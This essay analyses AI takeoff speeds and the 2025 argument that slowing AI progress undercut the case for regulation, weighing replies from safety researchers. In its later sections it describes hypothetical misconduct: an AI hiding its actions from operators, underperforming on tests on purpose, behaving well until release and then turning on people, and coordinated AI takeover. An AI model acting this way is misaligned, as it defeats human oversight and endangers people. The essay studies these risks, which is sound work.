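# Catastrophic AI risk and fast takeoff in the slowdown argument against regulation

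## What do fast takeoff, slow takeoff and catastrophic risk mean?

In AI forecasting, *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Researchers disagree about whether this would take days, years or decades. The disagreement matters for policy because many early warnings about AI described a very quick takeoff that would leave people no time to correct a mistake. In August 2025, White House advisers and several commentators argued against regulation on the grounds that AI was improving only gradually, so the warnings had proved wrong and policymakers could set them aside. Whether this *slowdown argument* works depends a good deal on what "fast", "slow" and "catastrophic" mean, and writers on AI use each word in more than one way.

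### The intelligence explosion

*Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, from History of Information, traces the idea of a runaway takeoff to a 1965 paper by the British mathematician I. J. Good. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one again, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The term now covers any feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that progress keeps accelerating. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research institute GovAI, describes it as years of AI progress compressed into months or less.

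Good gave a reason to expect a loop but no reason to expect any particular speed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom tried to supply one in the book *Superintelligence* (2014), with a formula that *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, reproduces:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. While people do the research, effort grows about as fast as budgets and staff do. At what Bostrom calls the crossover, the AI itself starts to supply most of the effort. If effort is then proportional to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls, growth is faster than exponential. If it rises steeply enough, self-improvement peters out. Bostrom thought recalcitrance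 would probably fall and expected takeoff to last years at most, though he did not rule out a longer one. The summary finds his argument unpersuasive and identifies as most controversial the assumption that AI at human level would either be close to crossover already or be growing explosively before it got there.

Part of this feedback loop already exists, since AI systems now do some AI research. GovAI cites a report from the AI company Anthropic that, as of August 2026, AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Only thousands of people work on frontier AI research, and a company can copy an AI researcher at will, so full automation could add the equivalent of millions more. The 26% figure doesn't measure how much faster research has become, however, and even a million extra researchers may have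 to wait for training runs, which take months, and for chip factories, which take longer.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) puts this point mathematically in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He shows that the common picture of an intelligence explosion, a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date, requires the generation time (the time for one trip around the loop) to approach zero rapidly. Infinitely many trips would have to fit into a finite period. They would all fit into two years if the first took twelve months and each later one took half as long as the one before, but they could never fit if every trip took at least three months. Even then, ability could grow faster than exponentially if each trip yielded a bigger proportional gain than the last. So ruling out the infinite curve does not rule out a takeoff that is over within a year.

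People still disagree about whether anything like this will happen. On 27 September 2026 the futurist Ramez Naam published *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a sceptic's case. A day later Bradley Olson of Axios reported in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* that AI pioneers had warned that the world is not ready for an intelligence explosion.

### How fast is fast?

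Bostrom sorted takeoffs by length. A fast one takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. He sorted them this way because different responses are feasible in each, since most legislatures can act within decades but none can within days.

Bostrom's cutoff for a fast takeoff is somewhat too short for questions about regulation. Even a takeoff of eight months would not give most societies time to notice a serious mistake, agree on what went wrong and fix it. It therefore makes sense to call a takeoff *fast* if it takes anywhere from hours to about a year, and *slow* if it takes several years or decades. In both cases AI ends up far more capable than people.

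In the 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed defining takeoff speed by the growth of world output, which economists already estimate every year, instead of by vague thresholds such as "human-level" and "superintelligent". Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. At growth of 3% a year, output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Even a "slow" takeoff therefore involves growth far beyond anything in modern experience, and may lead to even faster growth within a few years.

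In *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), the research group AI Impacts looked for past cases that fail a scaled version of this test, in which the economy doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found one apparent case between 4000 and 3000 BC and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of agriculture. The Industrial Revolution was not among them, so it counts as slow by this standard.

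A known weakness of the test is that AI might improve steadily for years while remaining too small a part of the economy to show up. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* raises this problem, and a commenter there, evidently Christiano, calculates where the boundary lies. Suppose AI can fully replace human work, so world output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from 100% to 300% of human output, which takes the total from 200 to 400. Four years before that year began, AI output was about 1% of human output and the total was about 101, so a little growth in human output is enough to complete a four-year doubling, and the takeoff barely counts as slow. If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the total first doubles in a year that begins with AI at an eighth of human output. In the four years before that,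 AI had added only about 12% to the total, so the takeoff counts as fast, even though AI ability may have climbed smoothly. The commenter put the chance of a fast takeoff by this test at 40–50%, up from 30%, with nearly all of it in worlds close to the boundary.

Epoch AI points out in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) that growth in output may be a poor guide to when particular technologies, including bioweapons, will arrive. It thinks it quite plausible that AI would improve very quickly once AI research is automated. How quickly the physical world would then change is a separate question that few people have studied.

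Christiano's essay mainly argues that a slow takeoff is more likely than a fast one, because before anyone builds an extremely intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that changes the world almost as much. Christiano argues that in a slow takeoff AI would have "a larger impact on the world, sooner", since weaker systems would already be transforming the economy before anyone built a superintelligent one. This is nearly the reverse of how people tend to understand "slow takeoff", which is that not much happens for a long time. On the fast view, those weaker systems matter little, and the world looks fairly normal until superintelligent AI arrives.

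In a 2021 debate with Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of the fast view, went through the essay passage by passage and called the phrasing disingenuous. He argued that a slow takeoff brings large effects "sooner" relative to the arrival of superintelligence, but people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence later, so the large effects may also come later, counting from today. That seems right, but Christiano's claim holds if the date of superintelligence is fixed, and that is the comparison that matters for a government that wants to know what the years *before* that date will be like.

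Christiano's forecast has since become much more urgent. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Christiano said in November 2026 that very rapid progress was coming very soon and that AI could take over within six to twelve months, and he called for a pause.

### What the word "slow" runs together

*Timelines* are estimates of when AI will reach a given level, such as matching human professionals. Takeoff speed is how fast things go after that. A person can expect human-level AI in 2028 and a takeoff of thirty years, or human-level AI in 2070 and a takeoff of a week. Raemon, in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, complains that "slow takeoff" sounds like a prediction of long timelines and will mislead policymakers who are new to the subject, and prefers "smooth" and "sharp". Ajeya Cotra, on the blog Planned Obsolescence,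 suspects that much of the remaining disagreement about risk is about takeoff speed. Many people who are relaxed about AI now expect human-level systems within a few years but doubt that such systems would transform the world quickly.

Progress can be very fast without a *discontinuity*, which is a sudden jump in capability from one system to the next. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander (2023) illustrates this by comparing a forecast by Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down safely. Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* starts from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and assumes that training AI able to do all of them takes about 10,000 times as much effective computing power. Davidson expected ability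 to rise smoothly across that gap in only about three years. He expected the next step, to AI far better than people, to take between one and twelve months, which is a fast takeoff even though no single system leaps ahead of its predecessor.

Smooth gains in ability also do not guarantee smooth effects. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators. If it has something to hide, it has good reason to wait. A slightly better system that can hide everything has no such reason, so a small gain in skill could produce a large change in behaviour.

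The number of leading actors is a separate question from takeoff speed. Alexander describes two rival schools that each combine claims about speed, the number of actors and the outcome. One, around Open Philanthropy, expected a takeoff that was gradual, spread across many actors and potentially survivable. The other, around Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected it to be sudden, dominated by a single AI and catastrophic. Speed does affect the number of actors. As Cotra notes, if a six-month lead in AI means a lead of centuries in weapons technology, whoever is ahead probably gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to overpower everyone else. Bostrom's argument from speed to catastrophe depends on this step. But two equally advanced companies could go through a fast takeoff at the same time, and a slow takeoff could still leave one government in charge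 if it controlled most of the world's advanced chips.

The last thing that people fold into "slow" is mildness, as though gradual change could only do moderate harm. Severity needs its own scale.

### Serious, catastrophic and existential harm

A *serious* harm hurts many people, but society can recover from it. Examples include a wave of AI-assisted fraud or an attack that shuts a region's hospitals for a week. *Catastrophic risk* is the risk of mass death or damage on a very large scale, up to the end of humanity. An engineered pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be a catastrophe, but humanity would survive it. *Existential risk* is the narrower risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. Such a loss of control could in principle happen without mass death.

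Every existential disaster is also a catastrophe, so a catastrophe is at least as likely as an existential disaster, and may be far more likely. This matters for the slowdown argument because showing that extinction requires a fast takeoff, and that a fast takeoff will not happen, would not rule out a hundred million deaths unless those also required a fast takeoff. The case for regulating catastrophic risk therefore does not depend on extinction being likely, or even possible.

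### Three possible worlds

AI could go through a fast takeoff, or a slow one that gives people years or decades to react. Progress could also *stall*, meaning that it stops permanently or for a very long time before AI becomes far more capable than people.

A stall is a stronger claim than it may sound, because it requires progress to stop. In Alexander's "no takeoff" world, AI doesn't speed up AI research and the field advances at a constant rate. If that continues for long enough, AI still passes human ability and keeps improving, which makes this a slow takeoff.

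People who make the slowdown argument tend to infer a stall from the absence of a fast takeoff, which overlooks the possibility of a slow one. Suppose, for illustration, that the starting probabilities are 30% for a fast takeoff, 50% for a slow takeoff and 20% for a stall, and that new evidence rules out the fast takeoff but has no bearing on the other two. The slow takeoff rises to about 71% and the stall to about 29%, so the slow takeoff is still two and a half times as likely. Changing that ratio requires evidence that would be more likely in a stall than in a slow takeoff, such as several years in which much larger training runs produced no better models. One disappointing product launch is poor evidence of a stall, because a slow takeoff would also include plenty of them.

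A modest improvement in AI before it reaches roughly human-level ability is also poor evidence against a fast takeoff, since takeoff by definition begins at that level. In 2021, Yudkowsky mainly expected economic growth to stay ordinary, at about 5% a year, until AI abruptly killed everyone. Alexander remarks that even in Davidson's more gradual forecast, journalists would have time to publish a few articles calling the fears overblown.

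## How did slower progress become an argument against AI regulation, and how did safety researchers reply?

In early 2025 the heads of several AI companies were predicting *AGI* (artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can do everything people can do at least as well as they can) within a few years. Goldman (2025) collects some of these forecasts in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested that AGI might arrive in 2025. Elon Musk said 2025 or 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said 2027, and Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, said in April that it would take three to five years.

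OpenAI released GPT-5 in early August. The model beat its predecessors on benchmarks, but by less than its name and Altman's advertising had led people to expect. The launch also went badly, because the software had bugs and OpenAI abruptly shut off its older models, then had to bring them back. Altman had written in January that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, but by August he was calling AGI "not a super-useful term".

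Some opponents of AI regulation took GPT-5 as support for a position they already held. Months earlier, Congress had been considering a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing almost any AI law for ten years. Zvi Mowshowitz discusses the bill in *In which I make the mistake of fully covering an episode*, a complaint about the All-In podcast, which the White House adviser David Sacks co-hosted. By Mowshowitz's account, the hosts agreed several times that AI poses an existential risk, but also called the concerns raised at the first international AI safety summit discredited because the risks had not arrived yet. This earlier opposition to regulation helps explain why the slowdown argument caught on so quickly, though it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

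### What Sacks argued

Sacks, the White House special adviser for AI and crypto, posted about 600 words on X on Saturday, 9 August 2025, according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*. He opened the post, reproduced in full in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct*, by claiming that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". "Doomer" is a mostly unfriendly word for someone who thinks AI may cause a catastrophe. He thought these narratives depended on a rapid takeoff, in which the leading model improves itself, leaves its competitors behind and soon becomes a godlike superintelligence.

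Sacks thought the evidence contradicted a fast takeoff. The leading models scored about the same on benchmarks. Companies kept overtaking one another with new releases, which he said should be impossible once one of them had taken off. Models were also developing different strengths, such as coding or mathematics, whereas the doomers had expected one model to become good at everything.

Sacks praised AI's continued strong gains in quality, usability and price, and called the situation "Goldilocks". In his account, five American companies were competing hard, open-source models offered 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost, and people still had to set the goals and check the output. He also quoted the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan, who expected a balance of power among many combinations of people and AI, with no single dominant AGI. The post is therefore at least as much about progress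 being evenly spread as about it being slow, and people who cite it alongside complaints about GPT-5 tend to confuse the two.

Sacks hedged twice in the post. He wrote that the race was highly dynamic, "so this could change", and later that the market might shrink to a few companies once the investment boom ended. Neither hedge mentions AI taking over AI research, which is how most people who expect a fast takeoff think it would start. Two days later, Lichtenberg (2025) went through the post point by point in Fortune, in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, but left out both hedges.

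### The inference, step by step

To get from Sacks's observations to a conclusion about regulation, one needs something like this:

1. Predictions of AI catastrophe assume a fast takeoff.
2. No fast takeoff has happened. The leading models are close together and keep overtaking one another.
3. So no fast takeoff will happen.
4. So AI will not cause a catastrophe.
5. So governments do not need to regulate AI to prevent one.

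The "not yet" in step 2 does not establish the "never" in step 3. Companies overtaking one another in August 2025 is good evidence that none of them had taken off by then, but hardly anyone thought one had. A close race before a takeoff begins is about what one would expect whether the takeoff will be fast or slow. GPT-5 is evidence against Altman's suggestion that AGI might come in 2025, but very weak evidence against Schmidt's forecast, which still had between two and a half and five years to run. The close race is better evidence about how many companies would be near the front when a takeoff began, and it makes a world with one dominant AI somewhat less likely.

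The gap between steps 3 and 4 is more serious. Suppose the doomers had said that if there is a fast takeoff, there will be a catastrophe. It doesn't follow that there will be no catastrophe without a fast takeoff, just as "if it rains, the grass gets wet" doesn't imply that the grass stays dry under a sprinkler. Logicians call this mistake *denying the antecedent*. The inference is valid if it starts from the stronger claim that a catastrophe will happen *only* if there is a fast takeoff, but then someone has to show that this claim is true.

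Sacks's wording allows either reading. He was right that some warnings depend heavily on speed. One example comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, a scenario in which automated AI research leads to an intelligence explosion. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group predicts a self-improvement loop within two to ten years and treats this as its main disagreement with people who think AI will be an ordinary technology. If the loop never happens, the group loses a large part of its case. But that would not refute other arguments for catastrophic risk, and Sacks does not discuss, for instance, someone using AI to help make a biological weapon.

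Srinivasan's balance-of-power argument is a better reason to accept step 4, because it does not rely on the logical slip. If many AIs are about equally strong, any one that tries to seize control has to overcome the rest, which is a reason to doubt that a single system could take over. The argument assumes, though, that the other AIs would oppose the one seizing control. A balance of power also offers little protection against harms that a small group could cause without overpowering anyone.

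Even if the risk is small, step 5 does not follow. Governments regulate nuclear power stations and airliners although serious accidents are rare, because the accidents are very bad and some of the precautions work. A rule's drawbacks and benefits are separate questions from how fast AI improves. A person could also think the risk was large and still oppose a rule that did more harm than good. Sacks worries that governments and companies would jointly use AI for censorship and control, which is an objection to some kinds of regulation whether takeoff is fast or slow.

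### Who took which steps

Sacks asserted the first two steps outright. He did not say that a fast takeoff would never happen, but he dismissed "apocalyptic pronouncements", which comes close to asserting step 4. The post does not mention AI safety regulation, but his other statements make his view of it clearer. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that in October 2025 Sacks accused the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of using fear to get rules that would favour Anthropic.

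Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, went further in a shorter post that August. He wrote that the "notion of imminent AGI" had been a harmful distraction and was "now effectively proven wrong". Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* quotes this remark next to Sacks's. Krishnan was talking about timelines, whereas Sacks was mainly talking about takeoff, and Krishnan also dropped Sacks's hedge. GPT-5 could show that AGI was not coming within a few months, and perhaps that it was unlikely within a year, but it could not prove anything about 2028 or 2030, which would still be imminent for a government that has to write laws and train staff.

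The economist Tyler Cowen, who co-writes Marginal Revolution, endorsed Sacks's post but made a more modest claim. He liked GPT-5 but thought it was, if anything, evidence against the more extreme scenarios, including utopian ones. He did not draw a conclusion about regulation from this. His position is the easiest of these to defend, though how much one model should change anyone's view depends on whether it was really below the trend.

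In an article on whether AI was hitting a wall, the Financial Times cited analysts who said that "with AGI no longer considered a risk", the government had turned to making American chips and models dominant worldwide. Mowshowitz replied in *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* (2025) that the administration had been pursuing market share for American chips for months, so GPT-5 could not have caused the policy. The dates support him, but a disappointing model could still make the policy easier to defend, and Mowshowitz himself worried that it would mislead officials who had not yet made up their minds.

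Outside government, Freethink's *The AI vibe shift* gave a reason to think that gradual progress is safe. The essay argues that engineers make technology safe as they build it, because nobody would drive a car that sometimes blew up. This argument works reasonably well for faults that hurt the customer, but much less well when the harm falls on somebody else. For example, a person who wants an AI's help attacking a hospital's computers has no reason to complain if the AI provides it.

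### The reply that progress had not slowed

Most of the immediate responses disputed the facts. Mowshowitz compared the reaction to GPT-5 with the panic of January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a good model called r1 and many people wrongly concluded that China had caught up. He thought people were now wrongly concluding that American progress had stopped. OpenAI had built GPT-5 to be cheap to run, without using much more computing power than before. Many critics had judged it by its quick default version and had not tried the slower one that reasons at length. OpenAI had also already released much of the improvement since GPT-4 under other names, including GPT-4o, o1 and o3, so GPT-5 was a small step up from o3 but a very large one from GPT-4.

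Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the same White House earlier that year, made a similar comparison. He judged the improvement from GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 to o3 in April 2025 to be bigger than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and said that people who saw a slowdown in GPT-5 were fooling themselves. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, explained why observers could disagree so much about the pace. He said that models at any given speed and price improve steadily, but slower and more expensive ones improve faster, and companies have better models in-house than the public can use, so people who only use free chatbots see the least progress. The Financial Times at first printed only Brundage's remark that it made sense for people to focus on applications, and later added the other half of his comment, that the technology was still advancing very rapidly.

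Later measurements supported this reply. In January 2026 Rob Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, cited an index that the research group Epoch AI built from many benchmarks. The best available model's score rose about twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and GPT-5 was in the middle of the faster trend. Wiblin noted that the index had few data points from 2022 and 2023, so the pace may have been constant all along, which would still not be a slowdown.

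Forecasters did become less excited in the second half of 2025, but they had better reasons than GPT-5's launch. Companies had hoped that models trained to reason about mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer, would also get much better at messier jobs such as organising an event, but mostly they didn't. More than two-thirds of the gain from reasoning models seems to have come from letting them think for longer. Models can be given a minute to think instead of none, but the world does not have enough chips to give them a hundred minutes for ordinary use. Over the year to January 2026, the estimate for strong AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from July 2031 to November 2033. Mowshowitz said on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that he too had modestly lengthened his timelines, although he considered GPT-5 to be on trend. In late 2025 it was reasonable to think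 both that AI had been improving quickly and that AGI would take a couple of years longer than it had seemed in the spring.

A more basic limitation is that this reply disputes whether progress was slow but doesn't address whether slow progress would make AI safe. If safety researchers had no other reply, the case for regulation would get stronger or weaker with every product launch. Mowshowitz did not rest his case entirely on fast progress. He accepted that AI might stall before AGI, perhaps permanently, and objected to people claiming to *know* that AGI was a long way off.

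### The reply that ten or twenty years is still soon

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued that moderate changes in timelines should not change policy much. In his view, a median of 15 years makes little practical difference compared with a median of 6. A median here is the date by which a forecaster thinks there is an even chance of AGI, so a 15-year median still leaves plenty of probability on earlier dates. As a rough illustration, suppose that the chance of AGI arriving is the same every year:

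| Median forecast | Chance within 3 years | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 29% | 69% |
| 15 years | 13% | 37% |

A 37% chance within a decade is high for a technology that might be catastrophic. Greenblatt thought that strategy should perhaps change substantially if the probability of fully automating AI research within three years rose from 20% to 50%. He also thought that takeoff speed mattered much more than timelines to the case that AI is risky. His argument therefore answers Krishnan well, but it does not answer Sacks's claim that the danger depends on a rapid takeoff.

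The journalist Garrison Lovely found similar views when he interviewed 20 people who study or advocate AI safety and governance for a December 2025 feature in MIT Technology Review. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of deep learning. According to Lovely, most had lengthened their timelines slightly over the previous year, but they still thought AGI was possible and very dangerous, and generally still favoured more regulation. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that the case for concern "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, pointed out that people used to expect AGI in many decades and now mostly expect it within 20 years. She would want a lot of people working on the problem even if AGI were merely possible within 30 years.

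Some safety researchers sounded relieved as well as worried. The researcher Jeffrey Ladish told Lovely, "Thank God we have more time." Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, thought that policy was getting worse and called the posts by Sacks and Krishnan "deranged and/or dishonest". These reactions are compatible, because extra years make a catastrophe less likely if people use them to prepare, and Kokotajlo was complaining that the government was treating them as a reason not to prepare.

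These people were already committed to AI safety, so it's not very surprising that one disappointing model didn't change their minds. Gary Marcus's view is more telling because he almost entirely accepts the factual half of the slowdown argument but rejects its conclusion. Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised the hype around language models for years, took GPT-5 as confirmation that making models bigger was bringing diminishing returns. Yet in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* he agrees with the doomers on the need to prepare, and his author's note calls for much more work on AI safety because even 10 to 20 years is "not a lot".

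Laws take time, which is one reason to start early. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from formal proposal to law in force, and companies then had years more to comply with parts of it. Technical research on keeping AI under control may take even longer. But acting early has drawbacks too. Rules written for the AI of 2025 may fit the AI of 2035 badly, and people who keep announcing that AGI is nearly here lose credibility when it doesn't come. Marcus adds that the doomers' warnings gave AI companies more power than they deserve, largely on the strength of promises the companies haven't kept. If AGI is far off, that therefore supports research and preparation more clearly than it supports expensive restrictions on today's models.

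### The reply that the danger does not need a fast takeoff

Of these replies, only the claim that slow progress could still end in catastrophe directly disputes the step from "no fast takeoff" to "no catastrophe". Max Harms, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), made the claim most clearly in this period, in his September 2025 essay *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He was responding to Clara Collier's review of a book, not to Sacks. Collier, an editor, also takes the risk from superintelligent AI seriously.

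The book was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *More Was Possible*, Collier argued that the book's conclusion depends on a fast takeoff, which the book barely defended. If AI improves continuously, she argued, people can study weaker systems and learn from mistakes before they face one that could defeat them. She reported that Yudkowsky, after seeing an earlier version of her review, told her that his arguments do not depend on a fast takeoff, but she disagreed.

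Harms sided with Yudkowsky. Even if capabilities grow fairly slowly, he wrote, "the likeliest outcome is still catastrophe". He noted that the takeover story in the book deliberately features AIs that cannot improve themselves much until after people have lost control. The book also allows for thousands of superhuman AIs that wait and then act together, which challenges the idea that a balance of power would keep people safe. Harms agreed that going slowly helps, and wanted regulation to slow AI down for that reason. But he argued that practice on weak systems cannot replace practice on a system strong enough to take over the world, where a failure would be permanent.

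Replying to Harms, Collier withdrew her strongest wording about an intelligence explosion. She still held that the book's scenario only makes sense if there is a radical discontinuity between the first AGI and earlier systems. This left them disagreeing mainly about how much people can learn from weaker AI. That question is narrower than the question of speed and harder to settle with benchmark scores.

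Even if Collier is right, proponents of the slowdown argument would need much more than the absence of a fast takeoff to show that there is no serious risk. She was criticising the book's claim that catastrophe is nearly *certain*, and she accepted that increasingly capable AIs, built into economies and armies, would have a real chance of taking over the world.

### What has happened to the premise since

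The premise that AI was improving only slowly looked weaker by late 2026 than it had in August 2025. In October 2025, Clark could only warn that AI might eventually learn to improve itself, and Albergotti presented this possibility as the main reason to think Sacks's verdict premature. In the January episode, Wiblin still saw a real chance of a much longer and slower takeoff, and said he would be shocked to see AI research fully automated in 2027. By August 2026, AI systems were doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development, according to figures that GovAI cites.

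Sacks's observation about competition has held up better, since no company has pulled so far ahead that the others cannot catch up. There has also been no fast takeoff, and sceptics such as Ramez Naam still argue that there won't be one. Krishnan's claim has held up worst. In November 2026, Christiano warned that AI could soon take over. His warning may well be wrong, but it would be odd to say that GPT-5 had disproved the idea behind it.

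The political mood also changed. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed him, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control. By then the White House was deciding who could have access to dangerous AI capabilities, according to Hashim's *Government control of AI has begun*.

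## Which arguments for AI catastrophe need a fast takeoff?

Sacks was partly right, because some of the best-known warnings about AI do depend on speed. The most detailed is in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which led many people to start working on AI safety. Bostrom combined three claims. The first AI to become superintelligent could gain a decisive strategic advantage. Intelligence does not guarantee good aims, so a superintelligent AI might care only about calculating the digits of pi. Almost any aim gives an AI a reason to gather resources and remove whatever might stop it, including people. Only the first claim depends on takeoff speed, but the argument needs it, because an AI with terrible aims might be unable to act on them without a decisive strategic advantage.

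### How a fast takeoff could produce a single winner

Bostrom compared the length of a takeoff with the usual lead in a technology race. He looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop, including the atomic bomb, satellites and long-range missiles. The gap between the leader and the runner-up ranged from one month, for putting a person in space, to about five years, for missiles with several independently aimed warheads. If a takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leading project will almost certainly finish before the next one starts its own. Bostrom thought several projects would very likely go through takeoff together if it lasts decades.

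For lengths in between, Bostrom gave the example of a takeoff lasting a year. The AI needs nine months to reach the crossover, where it starts to do most of the work of improving itself, and another three to become strongly superintelligent. A project with a six-month lead finishes when its rival is still three months short of the crossover. Bostrom called this takeoff moderate, although a year is short enough to count as fast for questions about regulation. If the same takeoff took ten years, the six-month lead would matter much less. When the leader finished, its rival would be two years past the crossover and only six months from finishing.

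A slow takeoff can still have a single winner if most of the progress comes at the end. Bostrom compared two projects to cyclists on a hill, where the gap widens once the leader reaches the top and starts down the other side. Sacks's point that AI companies kept overtaking one another in 2025 is evidence about competition before progress speeds up, but much weaker evidence about what happens afterward.

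Speed also affects how much people can learn during a takeoff. Bostrom wrote that in a slow takeoff they can try different approaches in turn, train experts and negotiate treaties, while in a fast one they have to rely on whatever they prepared beforehand. But he expected people to get only one chance at any speed, because nobody recovers from an existential catastrophe. A slow takeoff gives people more practice with AIs that are too weak to cause such a catastrophe, but they still can't try again after a stronger one causes it.

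### The treacherous turn

Practice on weak AIs is much less useful if they behave well only because they are weak. Bostrom used the term *treacherous turn* for the moment when such an AI stops cooperating and attacks. Suppose a company keeps an AI in an isolated test environment and will release it only if it behaves well. An AI with bad aims will behave as well as one with good aims if it is clever enough to see that it can achieve more after its release, so the company cannot tell the two apart by watching them. A clever AI might even fail some tests on purpose to seem less capable than it is.

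A treacherous turn can happen without deception. Bostrom also imagined an AI that aims to make its sponsor happy. At first it can only do this by working well, and the sponsor is increasingly pleased as it improves. Then it becomes capable enough to realise that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Nobody could have found a hidden plan before then, because the AI had not yet formed one.

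*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* reprints Bostrom's main illustration, which begins with gradual progress over years and decades. A driverless truck crashes, a military drone kills civilians, and some people predict disaster. But as the systems get smarter they have fewer accidents, and the public sensibly concludes that smarter AI is safer. Anyone who objects to the release of a dangerous system then has to explain away a long history of alarmists being wrong. In August 2025, Sacks likewise complained that doomers had been wrong. The resemblance shows that Bostrom expected people to cite years of uneventful progress as a reason for confidence, and that his argument is compatible with those years. It doesn't show that he was right, since alarmists would have the same record if AI were safe.

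A sudden jump in AI capabilities could take people by surprise. If AI improves in small steps, some systems should be capable enough to try to deceive their developers but too clumsy to succeed. Developers would never see such a failed attempt if one system is harmless and the next is unstoppable. Small steps might not produce a failed attempt either, if AIs learn to judge their chances before they are tempted to try. How much warning people get therefore depends on the order of these developments as well as their speed.

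### What happened when later arguments dropped the jump

In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, Adamczewski (2019) traced how the case for worrying about AI had changed since Bostrom's book. He concluded that Bostrom's arguments about a decisive strategic advantage, the impossibility of trial and error, and the treacherous turn all depended on a discontinuity. By 2019 many people had stopped assuming a discontinuity. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace still saw misalignment as the problem, but thought it could push human values aside gradually. Others worried about misuse, war between great powers, or competition eroding what people value.

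Adamczewski found that these newer arguments were generally less detailed, and that the dangers unrelated to misalignment were rarely existential in scale. Their smaller scale matters a good deal to someone concerned only with human extinction, but it gives little support to the slowdown argument, which must also rule out catastrophes that humanity would survive. The lack of detail is a reason to be unsure how likely these dangers are, but it isn't evidence that they are unlikely.

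Adamczewski's analysis also needs a correction. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out that people often confuse discontinuous progress with very fast progress. Bostrom's argument for a single winner needs a takeoff that is short compared with the leader's head start, and a smooth takeoff of two months would be enough. His argument that people would get no warning needs either a discontinuity or AIs that hide their aims well. In a smooth two-month takeoff, developers might catch several clumsy attempts at deception but have only days to work out what each one meant.

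A reader who summarised Adamczewski's essay explained why the newer arguments don't need a fast takeoff. One AI would have to be far ahead of the next-best AI to overpower everyone, but for people to lose control of the future to AIs in general, the AIs only have to be far ahead of people. A slow takeoff narrows the gap between AIs but still eventually puts them far ahead of people. Another reader observed that many people who worry about a sudden jump think it less than 50% likely, but still likely enough to prepare for. A few years of steady progress can't answer their concern, because it can't show that a jump is very improbable.

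Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described another gap in the classic case in an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He pointed out that the case usually contains two jumps. In the first, AI goes from having little effect on the world to matching a human mind within perhaps a day or a month, which Garfinkel called the "brain in a box" scenario. In the second, it goes from human level to superintelligence. Bostrom and Yudkowsky defended the second jump at length but tended to take the first for granted. Garfinkel thought AI might well take over human tasks a few at a time instead. The first system able to do everything a person can do would then already be much better than people at most of it, and would exist alongside many other powerful systems.

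Events since 2020 have supported Garfinkel about the earlier jump. Collier notes that Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the levels of a village idiot and Einstein, and it has now spent years there. The old picture was wrong about this, but we can't infer from that whether there will be a fast takeoff, because a takeoff is the later jump.

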